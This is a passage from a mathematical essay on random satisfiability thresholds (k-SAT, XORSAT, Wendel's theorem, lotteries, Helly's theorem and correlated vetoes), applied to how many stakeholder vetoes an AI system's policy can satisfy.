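With 20 frozen choices out of 100 and three-literal clauses, that is one chance in 1,000.

The proof first shows that few choices are frozen. Suppose we delete one choice's literal from every clause that mentions it. If that choice was frozen, no policy for the remaining choices satisfies all the clauses after the deletion, because such a policy would have worked with either answer to the deleted choice. A shortened clause is more restrictive than a full one, but about $2n^{1/k}$ full clauses are at least as likely to eliminate every policy, apart from a small error.

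The chance that a choice is frozen is therefore at most about the drop in the chance of a solution when the list grows by a small multiple of $n^{1/k}$ clauses. The chance of a solution can fall from one to zero only once, so these drops can't be large at many list lengths. Averaged over all the lengths in the process, the number of frozen choices is at most of order $n^{1/k}$, which is 100 for three-literal clauses and a million choices.

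Next, the proof shows that the moment of failure is predictable. It uses the Efron–Stein inequality, which limits the variance of a random quantity by adding up how much the quantity changes when each independent input, here a clause, is removed in turn. When few choices are frozen, removing one clause seldom postpones the failure for long. The standard deviation is therefore at most of order $n^{1/2+1/k}$, the same power of $n$ as in Carenini's window. For three-literal clauses this is $n^{5/6}$, which becomes negligible compared with the length of the list, which is proportional to $n$. For two-literal clauses the bound would be of order $n$, too weak to show that the moment of failure is predictable.

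The last part of the proof compares systems of different sizes. It divides the choices into two groups and replaces the clauses, one by one, with clauses that each mention choices from only one group. Each replacement makes a solution less likely or leaves its chance unchanged. For example, if 20 of 100 choices are frozen and all 20 are in the same group of 50, an ordinary three-literal clause eliminates every policy with probability 1 in 1,000. A clause confined to one group has an even chance of drawing from the group with the frozen choices, where it eliminates every policy with probability 8 in 1,000, so its overall probability is 4 in 1,000. An uneven split of frozen choices always raises the risk, because the average of two $k$-th powers is at least the $k$-th power of the average.

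One large system is thus at least as likely to have a solution as two separate smaller ones are to both have solutions, a property called superadditivity. Because the moment of failure is also predictable, the large system's step comes at a density no lower than the lower of the two smaller systems' steps, apart from an error that shrinks with size. Any very large system can be assembled from pieces of some moderate size, so its step can't be far below theirs. As systems grow, the step can't fall far below a density it has already reached, and the first-moment bound keeps it from rising above $2^k$, so it must converge to a fixed density.

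Gamarnik traces the superadditivity result to earlier work with Bayati and Tetali, and the proof's final step to Abbe and Montanari. The proof doesn't use Friedgut's theorem, and for random $k$-SAT it gives the sharp step as a by-product.

Zakharov has since adapted the proof to vetoes that forbid a combination and its exact opposite. Suppose an AI system has many safety monitors, each able to run on either of two models, and an auditor forbids three particular monitors from all running on the same model. Reversing every answer turns a compliant policy into another compliant policy, so no choice can be frozen. Zakharov instead groups choices whose answers are fixed relative to one another, and shows that a fixed threshold exists for every $k\ge3$. Each of these vetoes rules out twice as many policies as an ordinary clause of the same length, and for large $k$ the threshold is about half as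 high.

### How gradual the step is for small systems

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of choices grows without limit, but panels of stakeholders are small and often dispute only a few choices. The bounds on the scaling window don't help much at that scale because they leave out constant factors and only show how the window grows. For three-literal clauses, multiplying the number of choices by 1,000 multiplies Carenini's bound by about 316, so the bound shrinks by about two thirds as a share of the list. For two-literal clauses, the window is known to be of order $n^{2/3}$, so the same increase shrinks its share by nine tenths.

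At the smallest size, it is possible to calculate the curve exactly. With three choices and three-literal clauses, every clause mentions every choice and strikes out one of the eight policies. The system fails once random clauses have struck out all eight. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. After $m$ clauses, the chance that some policy survives is

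$$\sum_{j=1}^{7}(-1)^{j+1}\binom{8}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{8}\right)^m.$$

The chance that at least one policy survives is 91% after 12 clauses, 47% after 20 and just under 10% after 33. If each stakeholder brings one clause, each new stakeholder from the thirteenth to the thirty-third lowers the chance by about four percentage points on average, and no single stakeholder causes a sudden collapse.

The halfway point also comes later than the large-system threshold would suggest, at between 19 and 20 clauses, or about 6.5 per choice, because many clauses repeat earlier ones. For 20 choices, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a halfway point of 92 clauses, or 4.6 per choice, whereas a density of 4.267 would give 85. Their fitted formula for the halfway point, $4.17n+3.1n^{1/3}$, gives about 431 clauses for 100 choices, or 86 stakeholders with five clauses each, which is one stakeholder more than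 in the table. For very large systems the formula approaches 4.17 clauses per choice, slightly below the predicted 4.267, but it is based on direct measurements at the sizes that matter to a panel.

In the same experiments, the width of the decline grew roughly with the cube root of the number of choices. A fivefold increase, from 20 choices to 100, makes the decline only about 1.7 times as wide. A designer with 100 choices would therefore see a decline closer to a step, though it would still take many clauses to complete.

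### Vetoes that demand an exact match

Some requirements are more restrictive than a clause. Suppose a stakeholder insists that a system log its conversations if and only if exactly one of two other features is on. Any two of the three settings then determine the third. This is a parity constraint, because it fixes whether the number of "yes" answers among the listed choices is odd or even. A random list of parity constraints is an instance of random XORSAT.

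Every parity constraint rules out half the policies, no matter how many choices it involves. With $n$ choices and $m$ constraints, the expected number of compliant policies is therefore $2^{n-m}$, so the threshold can't exceed one constraint per choice. With ten more constraints than choices, the chance that any policy complies is at most one in 1,024.

The true threshold is slightly lower, and mathematicians know it exactly. Gao and Morrison (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold of random linear equations over finite commutative rings*, credit the result for three choices per constraint to Dubois and Mandler in 2002, and the results for longer constraints to later work. The threshold is lower because some choices appear in only one constraint. A designer can leave such a choice until last and use it to satisfy that constraint, so both can be set aside. This may leave other choices with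 only one constraint, so the process repeats until it reaches a core in which every choice appears in at least two constraints. The system becomes unsolvable when the core has more constraints than choices.

When each constraint mentions three choices, the formula gives a threshold of 0.918 constraints per choice, and the core contains about 63% of the choices at that point. The threshold rises to 0.977 with four choices per constraint and 0.992 with five. In a system with 100 choices, if each stakeholder brought five three-way parity constraints, the panel would reach its limit at about 18 stakeholders. Longer parity constraints could not raise that limit above 20, whereas adding a literal to ordinary clauses roughly doubles the limit for those clauses.

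A three-way parity constraint forbids four of the eight combinations, so it is equivalent to four three-literal clauses. Counted in clauses, the threshold for random parity constraints is about 3.67 per choice, compared with 4.267 for random three-literal clauses. Parity constraints are therefore restrictive mostly because of how many combinations they forbid, and less because of the pattern those combinations form.

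The threshold stays the same if each choice has three settings, five, or any other prime number, and the constraints use arithmetic modulo that number. Gao and Morrison found exceptions in some more general number systems, where a few constraints can contradict one another even when their links form a tree, with no loops. If the smallest such group has $t$ constraints, conflicts appear once the list reaches the order of $n^{1-1/t}$ constraints. The chance of a solution then declines gradually, however large the system. The flat demands with one literal follow the same pattern. Two are enough for a conflict, so the limit grows with $n^{1/2}$.

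This doesn't happen with clauses of two or more literals, because a tree of them always has a solution. The clause at the end of a branch contains a choice that appears in no other clause, so the designer can set that choice to satisfy the clause and then move on to the next one. Conflicts can only come from loops, and short loops are rare in a sparse random list. Carenini's proof relies on a closely related condition, that small groups of conflicting constraints are unlikely throughout the window. Stakeholders who repeatedly disagree about the same few choices would violate this condition.

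## What changes when policies can be adjusted by degree or mixed?

Many settings can be adjusted by degree, such as how readily a chatbot refuses a request or how long it keeps a transcript. A designer can also run several versions of a system at once and split requests among them. Either kind of flexibility can make it possible to meet every requirement when none of a few fixed policies does. For some random requirements, the gain has an exact formula.

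### Requirements as half-spaces

A policy with $d$ adjustable settings is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Take the current system as the starting point, and let $x_1,\dots,x_d$ be the changes a designer makes to its settings. A linear requirement gives each change a weight and demands a positive total:

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d>0.$$

A hospital might give each extra safety check a weight of 2 and each extra second of delay a weight of −1, so it accepts a new check only if it adds less than two seconds. The changes that meet a linear requirement form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line for two settings and a plane for three, but here "plane" means the boundary in any number of dimensions.

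Every boundary passes through the current system, because changing nothing gives a total of zero. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use. Here, each stakeholder must come out ahead. If they only asked not to be worse off, they could always agree to leave the system alone.

If a set of changes passes, the same changes at half or twice the size also pass. Only the direction of change matters, so a compliant policy exists exactly when some direction lies in all the half-spaces.

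### Counting regions

J. G. Wendel calculated the chance of a shared direction in 1962. Morrison (2013) explains the proof in *From Bocce to Positivity*. The proof treats the position of each boundary separately from the side that the stakeholder accepts.

Suppose $N$ planes pass through a common point and divide the space into regions. All policies in a region lie on the same side of every plane, so each region corresponds to one combination of accepted sides. There are $2^N$ combinations, but some may have no corresponding region. If each stakeholder is equally likely to accept either side, whatever the others accept, every combination has the same probability. The chance of a shared direction is therefore the number of regions divided by $2^N$.

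With two settings, three lines through a point make six regions. Six of the eight combinations are therefore possible, so the chance that some policy survives is 75%. With three settings, three planes make eight regions, and every combination is possible. A fourth plane crosses the first three along three lines, which divide the fourth plane into six pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, making 14 regions in total. That means 14 of the 16 combinations are possible, and the chance is 87.5%.

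The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If $r(N,d)$ is the number of regions, adding the last plane gives

$$r(N,d)=r(N-1,d)+r(N-1,d-1).$$

Ludwig Schläfli solved this counting problem in the early 1850s. Dividing his answer by $2^N$ gives Wendel's theorem, that the chance of a shared direction is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Hug and Schneider (2021) point out in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* that this is also the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With $N=2d$ stakeholders there are $2d-1$ tosses, which must produce either at most $d-1$ heads or at most $d-1$ tails. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance is exactly one half.

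For a system with ten settings, the formula gives the following values. The last column is $1/2^N$, since each half-space contains half of all directions.

| Stakeholders | Chance of a shared direction | Average share of directions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | 91% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 40 | 0.05% | 1 in a trillion |

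Each half-space rules out half of the directions, just as a parity constraint rules out half of the policies. Ten yes/no choices give only 1,024 policies, so more than ten random parity constraints will probably leave none. Ten continuous settings can accommodate about twice as many half-spaces because the safe set can become very narrow without disappearing. When the constraints of 20 stakeholders leave any shared direction, they leave about one in 524,000 directions on average, so a designer trying directions at random would rarely find one.

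The scaling window has a width of order $\sqrt d$. Hug and Schneider show that with $N=2d+c\sqrt d$ stakeholders, the chance that some policy survives approaches $\Phi(-c/\sqrt2)$ as $d$ grows, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The chance therefore falls from 90% to 10% between about $2d-1.8\sqrt d$ and $2d+1.8\sqrt d$ stakeholders. This range is about 182 to 218 stakeholders with 100 settings and about 14 to 26 with ten settings, where the decline is gradual relative to the size of the panel.

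If the ratio of stakeholders to settings is fixed at any value other than two, the chance that some policy survives every veto approaches 0% or 100% exponentially fast as the number of settings grows. With three stakeholders per setting, the chance is 3.1% for ten settings but about three in a billion for 100.

The result changes little if the boundaries don't pass through the current system. Suppose each stakeholder sets an absolute standard, so that the total must exceed some number other than zero. The space of policies is then a flat slice of a space with one more dimension, where the boundaries all meet at a point. Keeping to the side of that point that contains the slice adds one fixed half-space, and Morrison shows that fixing one half-space in advance doesn't alter Wendel's formula. If the settings can take any value and the two sides of each boundary are still equally likely, the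 halfway point moves only from $2d$ to $2d+1$.

### The symmetry behind the formula

*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) states the two conditions that Wendel's theorem requires. First, swapping the accepted and rejected sides for any group of stakeholders must not change the joint probabilities. Second, the lists of weights that any $d$ stakeholders use must be linearly independent with probability one. The stakeholders' requirements don't otherwise have to be independent. A hospital and an insurer can weigh the settings in almost the same proportions, as long as knowing which side the hospital accepts doesn't help predict which side the insurer accepts.

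The second condition can easily fail when stakeholders give every setting a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, or ignore most settings, because their lists of weights may then be linearly dependent. Tikhomirov (2023), in *On the Probability That Convex Hull of Random Points Contains the Origin*, proves that Wendel's formula still holds in such cases, with an error that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The proof assumes that the weights are statistically independent, symmetric around zero and rarely extreme.

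The first condition is harder to defend for AI systems. No stakeholder is likely to veto a medical chatbot for making too few dangerous errors, so the half-spaces share a preferred direction on that setting.

### Mixing versions of a system

Choo and colleagues study a designer who has a finite menu of options and can deploy a lottery over them, sending each request to an option chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Each stakeholder scores every option between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery if its expected score reaches the stakeholder's minimum. In the earlier example of two competing 60% demands, no lottery meets both. But a lottery can satisfy every stakeholder even when no single option does, as in their example with three options, labelled A, B and C here.

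| Deployment | Stakeholder 1 (minimum 0.6) | Stakeholder 2 (minimum 0.7) | Stakeholder 3 (minimum 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 25% A, 60% B, 15% C | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.32 |

Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject A, stakeholder 3 rejects B, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject C. The mixture meets everyone's minimum because B satisfies stakeholders 1 and 2, and stakeholder 3's minimum is so low that a small share of C is enough.

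Expected scores are weighted averages, so each stakeholder accepts the lotteries on one side of a flat boundary. Thomas Cover's 1966 result on random games therefore shows how much mixing can help. Suppose each stakeholder's score for each option, minus that stakeholder's minimum, is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. According to Morrison's account of the proof, the chance that some lottery over $M$ options satisfies $N$ stakeholders is Wendel's chance for $M+N$ half-spaces in $M$ dimensions. The extra $M$ half-spaces come from the requirement that no option has a negative share.

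The chance is exactly one half when there are as many stakeholders as options. In game terms, *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) notes that the side with more options almost always comes out ahead when it has well over $\sqrt n$ more options than the other side, which has $n$.

The table compares mixing with choosing one option from a menu of ten. The middle column uses the earlier formula for independent verdicts, where each stakeholder accepts each option with probability one half.

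| Stakeholders | Chance that a single option passes | Chance that a mixture passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 98% |
| 5 | 27% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 3.1% |

For a menu of 1,000 options, the expected number that pass falls to one at about ten stakeholders. If the options can be mixed, there is an even chance that some mixture passes with 1,000 stakeholders. The gain is this large only when every stakeholder's minimum lies in the middle of the range of scores. Averaging many options pulls a score towards the middle, so stakeholders who accept only the best few options would reject most mixtures, and mixing would help much less.

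### When mixing fails

Mixing suits requirements about average rates. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot with two versions. The strict version answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and turns down 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version answers 1% of risky prompts harmfully and turns down 2% of harmless requests. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital allows at most 9% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one meets both, with rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%. The calculation is exact because a mixture's rate is the weighted average of the versions' rates.

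If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version. The hospital's limit allows at most 70%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

A regulator that prohibits harmful replies altogether would rule out every mixture, even without the hospital. Mixing can produce any rate of harmful replies between 0.2% and 1%, but even the lowest of these, the strict version's 0.2%, violates a total prohibition.

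The model of Choo and colleagues allows for flat prohibitions. Suppose every option that a stakeholder accepts scores exactly the minimum, so that no option can make up for a worse one. The stakeholder then accepts a lottery only if it gives zero probability to every option they reject. If every stakeholder is like this, each possible outcome of an acceptable lottery must itself be acceptable to everyone, so mixing adds nothing. Cover's random model is no guide to such stakeholders, because it gives zero probability to a score that exactly equals the minimum.

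Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, identify a further difficulty when a stakeholder of this kind prohibits two or more options. Accept-or-reject answers show which lotteries the stakeholder accepts, but not how quickly a violation worsens as the forbidden options get a larger share.

The health-advice chatbot shows how much stakeholders may have to concede before mixing helps. Each of its eight policies breaks exactly one of the four vetoes. A designer could pick four policies that break different vetoes and use each in a quarter of conversations. Each veto would then be broken 25% of the time, and the mixture would comply if all four stakeholders tolerated that rate. No mixture can comply if all four set limits below 25%, because every conversation breaks one veto and the four rates must add up to 100%. Under the equal mixture, the privacy advocate would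 have to let staff read the transcripts of a quarter of all conversations, when the original veto allowed none.

### How many questions it takes

A designer often doesn't know the stakeholders' scores or minimums. Choo and colleagues study a designer who can only propose a lottery and ask a stakeholder whether it is acceptable. The designer tries to find a lottery that everyone accepts, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

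The designer can learn one stakeholder's boundary by asking first about each option alone, then about mixtures of one rejected and one accepted option. As the accepted option's share rises, the answer changes from no to yes at a single point, which the designer can locate by repeatedly halving the range of shares that contains it.

Choo and colleagues assume that all scores and minimums are multiples of some precision $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1, which makes it possible to find the exact point. With three options and a precision of 0.1, this takes eight questions for each of two points, and 19 in total for one stakeholder. $M$ options require at most on the order of $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. Without a limit on precision, no finite number would always be enough, since the only acceptable lottery might give an option any share between 0 and 1.

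Learning all $N$ boundaries takes on the order of $NM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, then finds an acceptable lottery or proves that none exists. Choo and colleagues offer two ways to avoid learning every boundary:

- The designer proposes a lottery and asks the stakeholders about it one at a time. When someone rejects it, the designer learns that person's boundary and proposes a new lottery that respects all the boundaries learned so far. The worst case is of order $N^2+NM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, but the method is much cheaper if only a few stakeholders object.
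- The designer learns the boundaries of a small random sample, proposes a lottery that suits them and asks everyone about it. Those who reject it become more likely to appear in the next sample. The expected number of questions is at most of order $NM\log N+\min\{N,M^3\log N\}\,M\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

With a short menu and very many stakeholders, the random method finds only a small fraction of the boundaries, but it still has to consult everyone. A designer who skips one stakeholder can't certify a lottery as acceptable to all, because that stakeholder might reject everything. When there are at least as many stakeholders as options, Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always correct needs at least on the order of $(N-M)+(M-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions in the worst case. Even a single stakeholder can require a number of questions proportional to $M$.

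Good predictions can reduce the number of questions. If the designer has a ranking of likely objectors and ends up learning $R$ boundaries, the first method takes at most on the order of $(N+M\log(1/\varepsilon))R$ questions. If the designer has a promising lottery from an earlier deployment and everyone accepts it, $N$ questions are enough. If someone rejects it, the designer can use its proportions as a starting point for finding each boundary. Wrong predictions can lead to unnecessary questions but not to a wrong verdict.

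These bounds assume that every answer is exact. In their later paper on violations, Teh and Goldberg think this assumption best suits automated tests with a fixed pass mark, because human reviewers may be unsure about proposals near their boundary.

### Finding the parties in conflict

A requirement is convex if, whenever two policies pass it, every blend of the two passes as well. Half-spaces are convex. A theorem that Eduard Helly published in 1923 says that if a finite number of convex requirements in $d$ dimensions have no common point, then some group of $d+1$ or fewer of them already has none. So when no policy passes, the requirements of at most $d+1$ stakeholders are enough to show why.

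When a policy varies along one dimension, each requirement is an interval on a line, and if no point satisfies every requirement, at least two of them must conflict with each other. The mixture of strict and lenient chatbots varies only in the strict version's share. The regulator requires a share of at least 87.5% and the hospital allows at most 70%, so their requirements conflict whatever the safety team wants.

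In two dimensions, the theorem says that four requirements must have a common point if every three of them do. To see why, choose a point $p_1$ that meets every requirement except perhaps the first, a point $p_2$ that meets every requirement except perhaps the second, and so on. There are two main cases:

- One point, say $p_4$, lies inside the triangle formed by the others. The other three points all meet requirement 4, so by convexity $p_4$ meets it too, and it already meets the rest.
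- The points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross, say the line from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and the line from $p_3$ to $p_4$. Both ends of the first line meet requirements 3 and 4, and both ends of the second meet requirements 1 and 2. The crossing point lies on both lines and therefore meets all four.

The same idea works in higher dimensions, and induction extends it to any number of requirements.

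The shares in a lottery over $M$ options add up to 100%, so the space of lotteries has $M-1$ dimensions. If no lottery passes, there is some group of at most $M$ stakeholders for whom no lottery is acceptable to every member. With three options and a thousand stakeholders, a designer can trace the failure to three people or fewer. Choo and colleagues show that their methods can identify such a group without further questions.

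The smallest group that cannot agree can be as large as the theorem allows. In another example from Teh and Goldberg, there are four options, and three stakeholders each want a different pair of the first three options to have at least 60% of the weight. Together, these demands require the first three options to have at least 90% of the weight, which leaves at most 10% for the fourth. A fourth stakeholder wants that option to have at least 30%, so no lottery satisfies everyone, although any three of the four stakeholders could agree.

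Under the conditions of Wendel's theorem, any $d$ of the random half-spaces share a direction. With ten settings, therefore, no group of ten stakeholders is ever in conflict, and the smallest conflicting groups always have exactly 11 members, the maximum possible. There may be many such groups, so persuading one member of one group to relent may not produce a compliant policy.

Helly's limit of $d+1$ doesn't apply to yes/no choices, because they can't be blended. The chatbot has three such choices, which give eight possible policies. If eight stakeholders each forbid a different policy, none is left, but removing any one veto makes a policy available again. The conflict therefore needs all eight vetoes, whereas Helly's limit would be four.

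## What does correlation among stakeholders do to the threshold?

Real stakeholders read the same evidence and share many values, so one stakeholder's approval of a policy usually makes another's more likely. The independent menu model leaves this out because it treats all verdicts as unrelated. A stakeholder who rejects one policy may also be likely to reject them all, and most demands about an issue may point the same way. Agreement about policies can let a menu survive a hundred times as many vetoes, while stakeholders who are strict about everything can make the size of the menu irrelevant.

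### Agreement about which policies are good

Suppose every policy has a quality that all stakeholders can partly see. Stakeholder $i$ gives a policy the score

$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,V+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $V$ is the policy's quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is the stakeholder's private opinion of it. Both are independent standard normal variables, so any two stakeholders' scores have correlation $\rho$. Each stakeholder accepts a policy with a positive score, which means half of all policies on average. Credit analysts use this one-factor model for loans that may default together, with the state of the economy in place of $V$. Applying it to vetoes is an interpretation.

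When $\rho=1/2$, a policy passes all $N$ vetoes if $V$ is larger than $-\varepsilon_i$ for every stakeholder. Each $-\varepsilon_i$ has the same distribution as $V$, so the policy passes if $V$ is the largest of $N+1$ independent draws from one distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of passing is $1/(N+1)$, compared with $1/2^N$ without correlation. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices*, note that Schläfli knew both values in the nineteenth century.

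With ten stakeholders, correlation raises a policy's chance of passing from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11. For a menu of 1,000 policies with independent qualities, the expected number of compliant policies falls to one at 999 vetoes, compared with about ten vetoes if the stakeholders are independent. At either point, the chance that at least one policy complies is about 63%.

For any positive correlation $\rho$, the chance that a policy passes is the average of $\Phi\big(Z\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}\big)^N$ over a standard normal variable $Z$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table uses this formula for a menu of 1,000 policies.

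| Correlation between scores | Share of policies on which two stakeholders agree | Vetoes at which the chance of a compliant policy drops below 99% | Vetoes at which the expected number reaches one | Vetoes at which the chance drops below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 12 | 16 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 18 | 29 | 121 |
| 1/3 | 61% | 40 | 92 | about 1,070 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 217 | 999 | about 99,500 |

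Even a weak correlation among stakeholders can raise the limit considerably. If two stakeholders reach the same verdict on 61% of policies instead of 50%, the limit rises from ten vetoes to 92.

Correlation also removes the sudden step. At a correlation of one half, the chance of a compliant policy is close to $1-e^{-M/N}$, so it depends only on the ratio of policies to vetoes. Lowering the chance to 1% takes about 460 times as many vetoes as lowering it to 99%. A larger menu of policies doesn't change that factor, whereas under independence it makes the decline look steeper.

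Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, proved the general form. For large $N$, the chance that a policy passes every veto behaves like

$$N^{\,1-1/\rho},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. It falls roughly as $1/N^4$ when the correlation is 0.2 and as $1/N^2$ when it is one third. The number of vetoes that a menu of $M$ policies can survive therefore grows roughly as $M^{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. Doubling the menu doubles the limit at a correlation of one half and raises it by about 40% at one third. With no correlation, doubling adds a single veto.

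These figures assume an even chance of approval. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, shows that the power of $N$ is the same for any approval rate. Making stakeholders more lenient multiplies the chance by a factor that can be large but grows more slowly than any power of $N$. Palaisti also proves that, for a fixed approval rate, the chance of unanimous approval always rises with the correlation.

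When rejections are rare, correlation can greatly raise the chance that a policy passes. In one of Palaisti's loan examples, each of 100 loans has a 2.5% chance of default. The chance that none defaults is 8% if the loans are independent and 51% if their correlation is 0.4. Similarly, a policy that each of 100 stakeholders would reject with 2.5% probability has about an even chance of passing if their opinions are this correlated.

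The large gains depend on there being some policies that almost all stakeholders would accept. At a correlation of one half and a 50% approval rate, a policy's appeal, meaning the share of possible stakeholders who would accept it, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so about one policy in 1,000 appeals to more than 99.9% of them. If no policy could appeal to more than 99%, the limit for the menu of 1,000 would drop from 999 vetoes to about 174, and beyond that the chance that any policy survives would fall exponentially again. A menu of near-copies has a similar weakness, because its policies all have nearly the same appeal and the designer gets few independent tries.

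### Stakeholders who reject everything

Agreement links different people's verdicts on the same policy. Linking one person's verdicts on different policies has the opposite effect. For example, two panels might each have 40 stakeholders, with each stakeholder having a 10% chance of rejecting any given policy. On the first panel, every verdict is independent. On the second, each stakeholder independently has a 10% chance of rejecting the whole menu and otherwise accepts all of it. Any given policy has a 1.5% chance of passing either panel. With 1,000 policies to choose from, the designer is almost certain to find one that satisfies the first panel, but still has only a 1.5% chance with the second.

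More generally, suppose each stakeholder independently rejects the whole menu with probability $\varepsilon$. Then the chance of a compliant policy is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

however many policies the menu contains. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 100 stakeholders, this limit is about 37%, and it falls below one half at 69 stakeholders. It also overrides the benefit of agreement. A panel of 1,000 stakeholders with correlated scores had a 63% chance of accepting something on a menu of 1,000 policies. If each of them also has a 1% chance of rejecting everything, the chance is at most 0.004%.

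Milder differences in strictness also lower the limit. Suppose each stakeholder accepts a share $p$ of the policies, where $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and verdicts are otherwise independent. Stakeholders still accept half the policies on average, but the limit depends on the average of $\ln(1/p)$. That average is 1 here, compared with 0.69 if everyone accepts exactly half, so the limit for 1,000 policies falls from ten vetoes to seven. At ten vetoes, the chance that at least one policy complies is 23% instead of 62%.

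This panel has the same mathematical form as the one with a score correlation of one half, except that the shared term belongs to the stakeholder instead of the policy. The limit is seven vetoes in one case and 999 in the other, so a designer who knows only that verdicts are correlated can't tell whether the menu will survive more vetoes or fewer.

Adding similar policies doesn't help when a stakeholder rejects everything on the menu. The designer has to find out what that person objects to and offer a different kind of policy, or the rules have to limit how much of the menu one person can block, as Dong and colleagues' rule does.

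### Demands that lean the same way

In random $k$-SAT, each literal is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but rules for AI systems may favor one of them, for example by tending to switch features off. In biased random $k$-SAT, each literal has the less common sign with probability $p$. The signs are equally likely when $p=1/2$, and a smaller $p$ means a stronger bias.

Larsson and Markström (2021), in *Biased random k-SAT*, proved that the threshold for two-literal clauses is exactly

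$$\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

clauses per choice. The reason lies in the chains of forced answers that settle whether two-literal clauses conflict. With $r$ clauses per choice, each step of a chain multiplies the number of newly forced answers by $4rp(1-p)$ on average, and contradictions become almost certain when this factor exceeds one. A lean makes chains shorter because most clauses that mention a choice already agree with its usual answer. The threshold is 1 at $p=0.5$, 2.8 at $p=0.1$ and 25 at $p=0.01$.

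For longer clauses, Larsson and Markström proved how fast the threshold grows, up to constant factors. As $p$ goes to zero, it grows like

$$p^{-(k-1)}.$$

Halving the share of minority literals thus doubles the threshold for two-literal clauses and quadruples it for three-literal clauses.

The lower bound comes from an algorithm called unit clause propagation, which settles one choice at a time. If some clause has only one literal left, the algorithm satisfies it. Otherwise it picks a choice at random and usually gives the more common answer. When it settles a choice that a clause mentions, the clause loses that literal with probability $2p(1-p)$ and is otherwise satisfied. A clause must lose $k-1$ literals to have only one left, which happens with probability about $(2p(1-p))^{k-1}$. The number of clauses can therefore grow in inverse proportion to this probability before clauses with one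 literal left appear faster than the algorithm can satisfy them.

The upper bound comes from a selective count of solutions, similar to the one that improved the first-moment bound. For three-literal clauses and very small $p$, it is about 300 times the lower bound. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the threshold grows but only loosely bounds its value. Larsson and Markström proved that near an even mix ($p=1/2$), the threshold rises only with the square of the distance from $1/2$, so a slight imbalance barely changes it.

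The physicists Ramezanpour and Moghimi-Araghi had derived the same growth rate earlier, in *Biased random satisfiability problems*, using an approximation that treats all the solutions as one connected group. They also solved more detailed equations numerically for three literals per clause. When $p$ was below about 0.17, they found no sign of the split into many separate groups of solutions that occurs before the threshold at an even mix. The change from solvable to unsolvable was still abrupt. These results depend on assumptions that nobody had proved for this model.

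For moderate leans, the best figures come from simulations in *Balanced K-SAT and Biased random K-SAT on trees* (Sumedha, Krishnamurthy and Sahoo, 2012). The paper's model differs slightly from the standard one because every choice appears in the same number of clauses. The table compares its three-literal results with the exact two-literal thresholds of the standard model.

| Share of minority literals | Two literals (proved) | Three literals (simulated) |
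|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| 45% | 1.01 | 4.45 |
| 40% | 1.04 | 4.75 |
| 35% | 1.10 | 5.30 |
| 30% | 1.19 | 6.28 |

A 70:30 lean raises the three-literal threshold by 44%, which is useful but much less than the gain from a strong lean. All the simulated values are within 2% of $4.36/(4p(1-p))^2$, so over this range the three-literal threshold rises roughly as the square of the two-literal threshold.

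### Prohibitions and the option of doing nothing

In the extreme case, every veto is a prohibition, and switching a feature off never violates one. A system that does nothing then satisfies every veto, however many there are, just as it satisfies Ammann's limits on harm.

The Harris inequality shows that many other policies tend to survive too. Theodore Harris proved it in 1960, and Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre later extended it, which is why mathematicians also call it the FKG inequality. Suppose a designer picks a policy by settling each choice independently at random. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of policies that pass two such prohibitions, then

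$$P(A\cap B)\ge P(A)\,P(B).$$

To see why, start with a system that has one choice, which is on with probability $q$. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the chances of passing the first prohibition with the feature on and off, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ the same chances for the second. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is

$$q(1-q)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0).$$

Switching the feature on can't help satisfy either prohibition, so both brackets are zero or negative and their product is zero or positive. The argument extends to any number of choices by induction.

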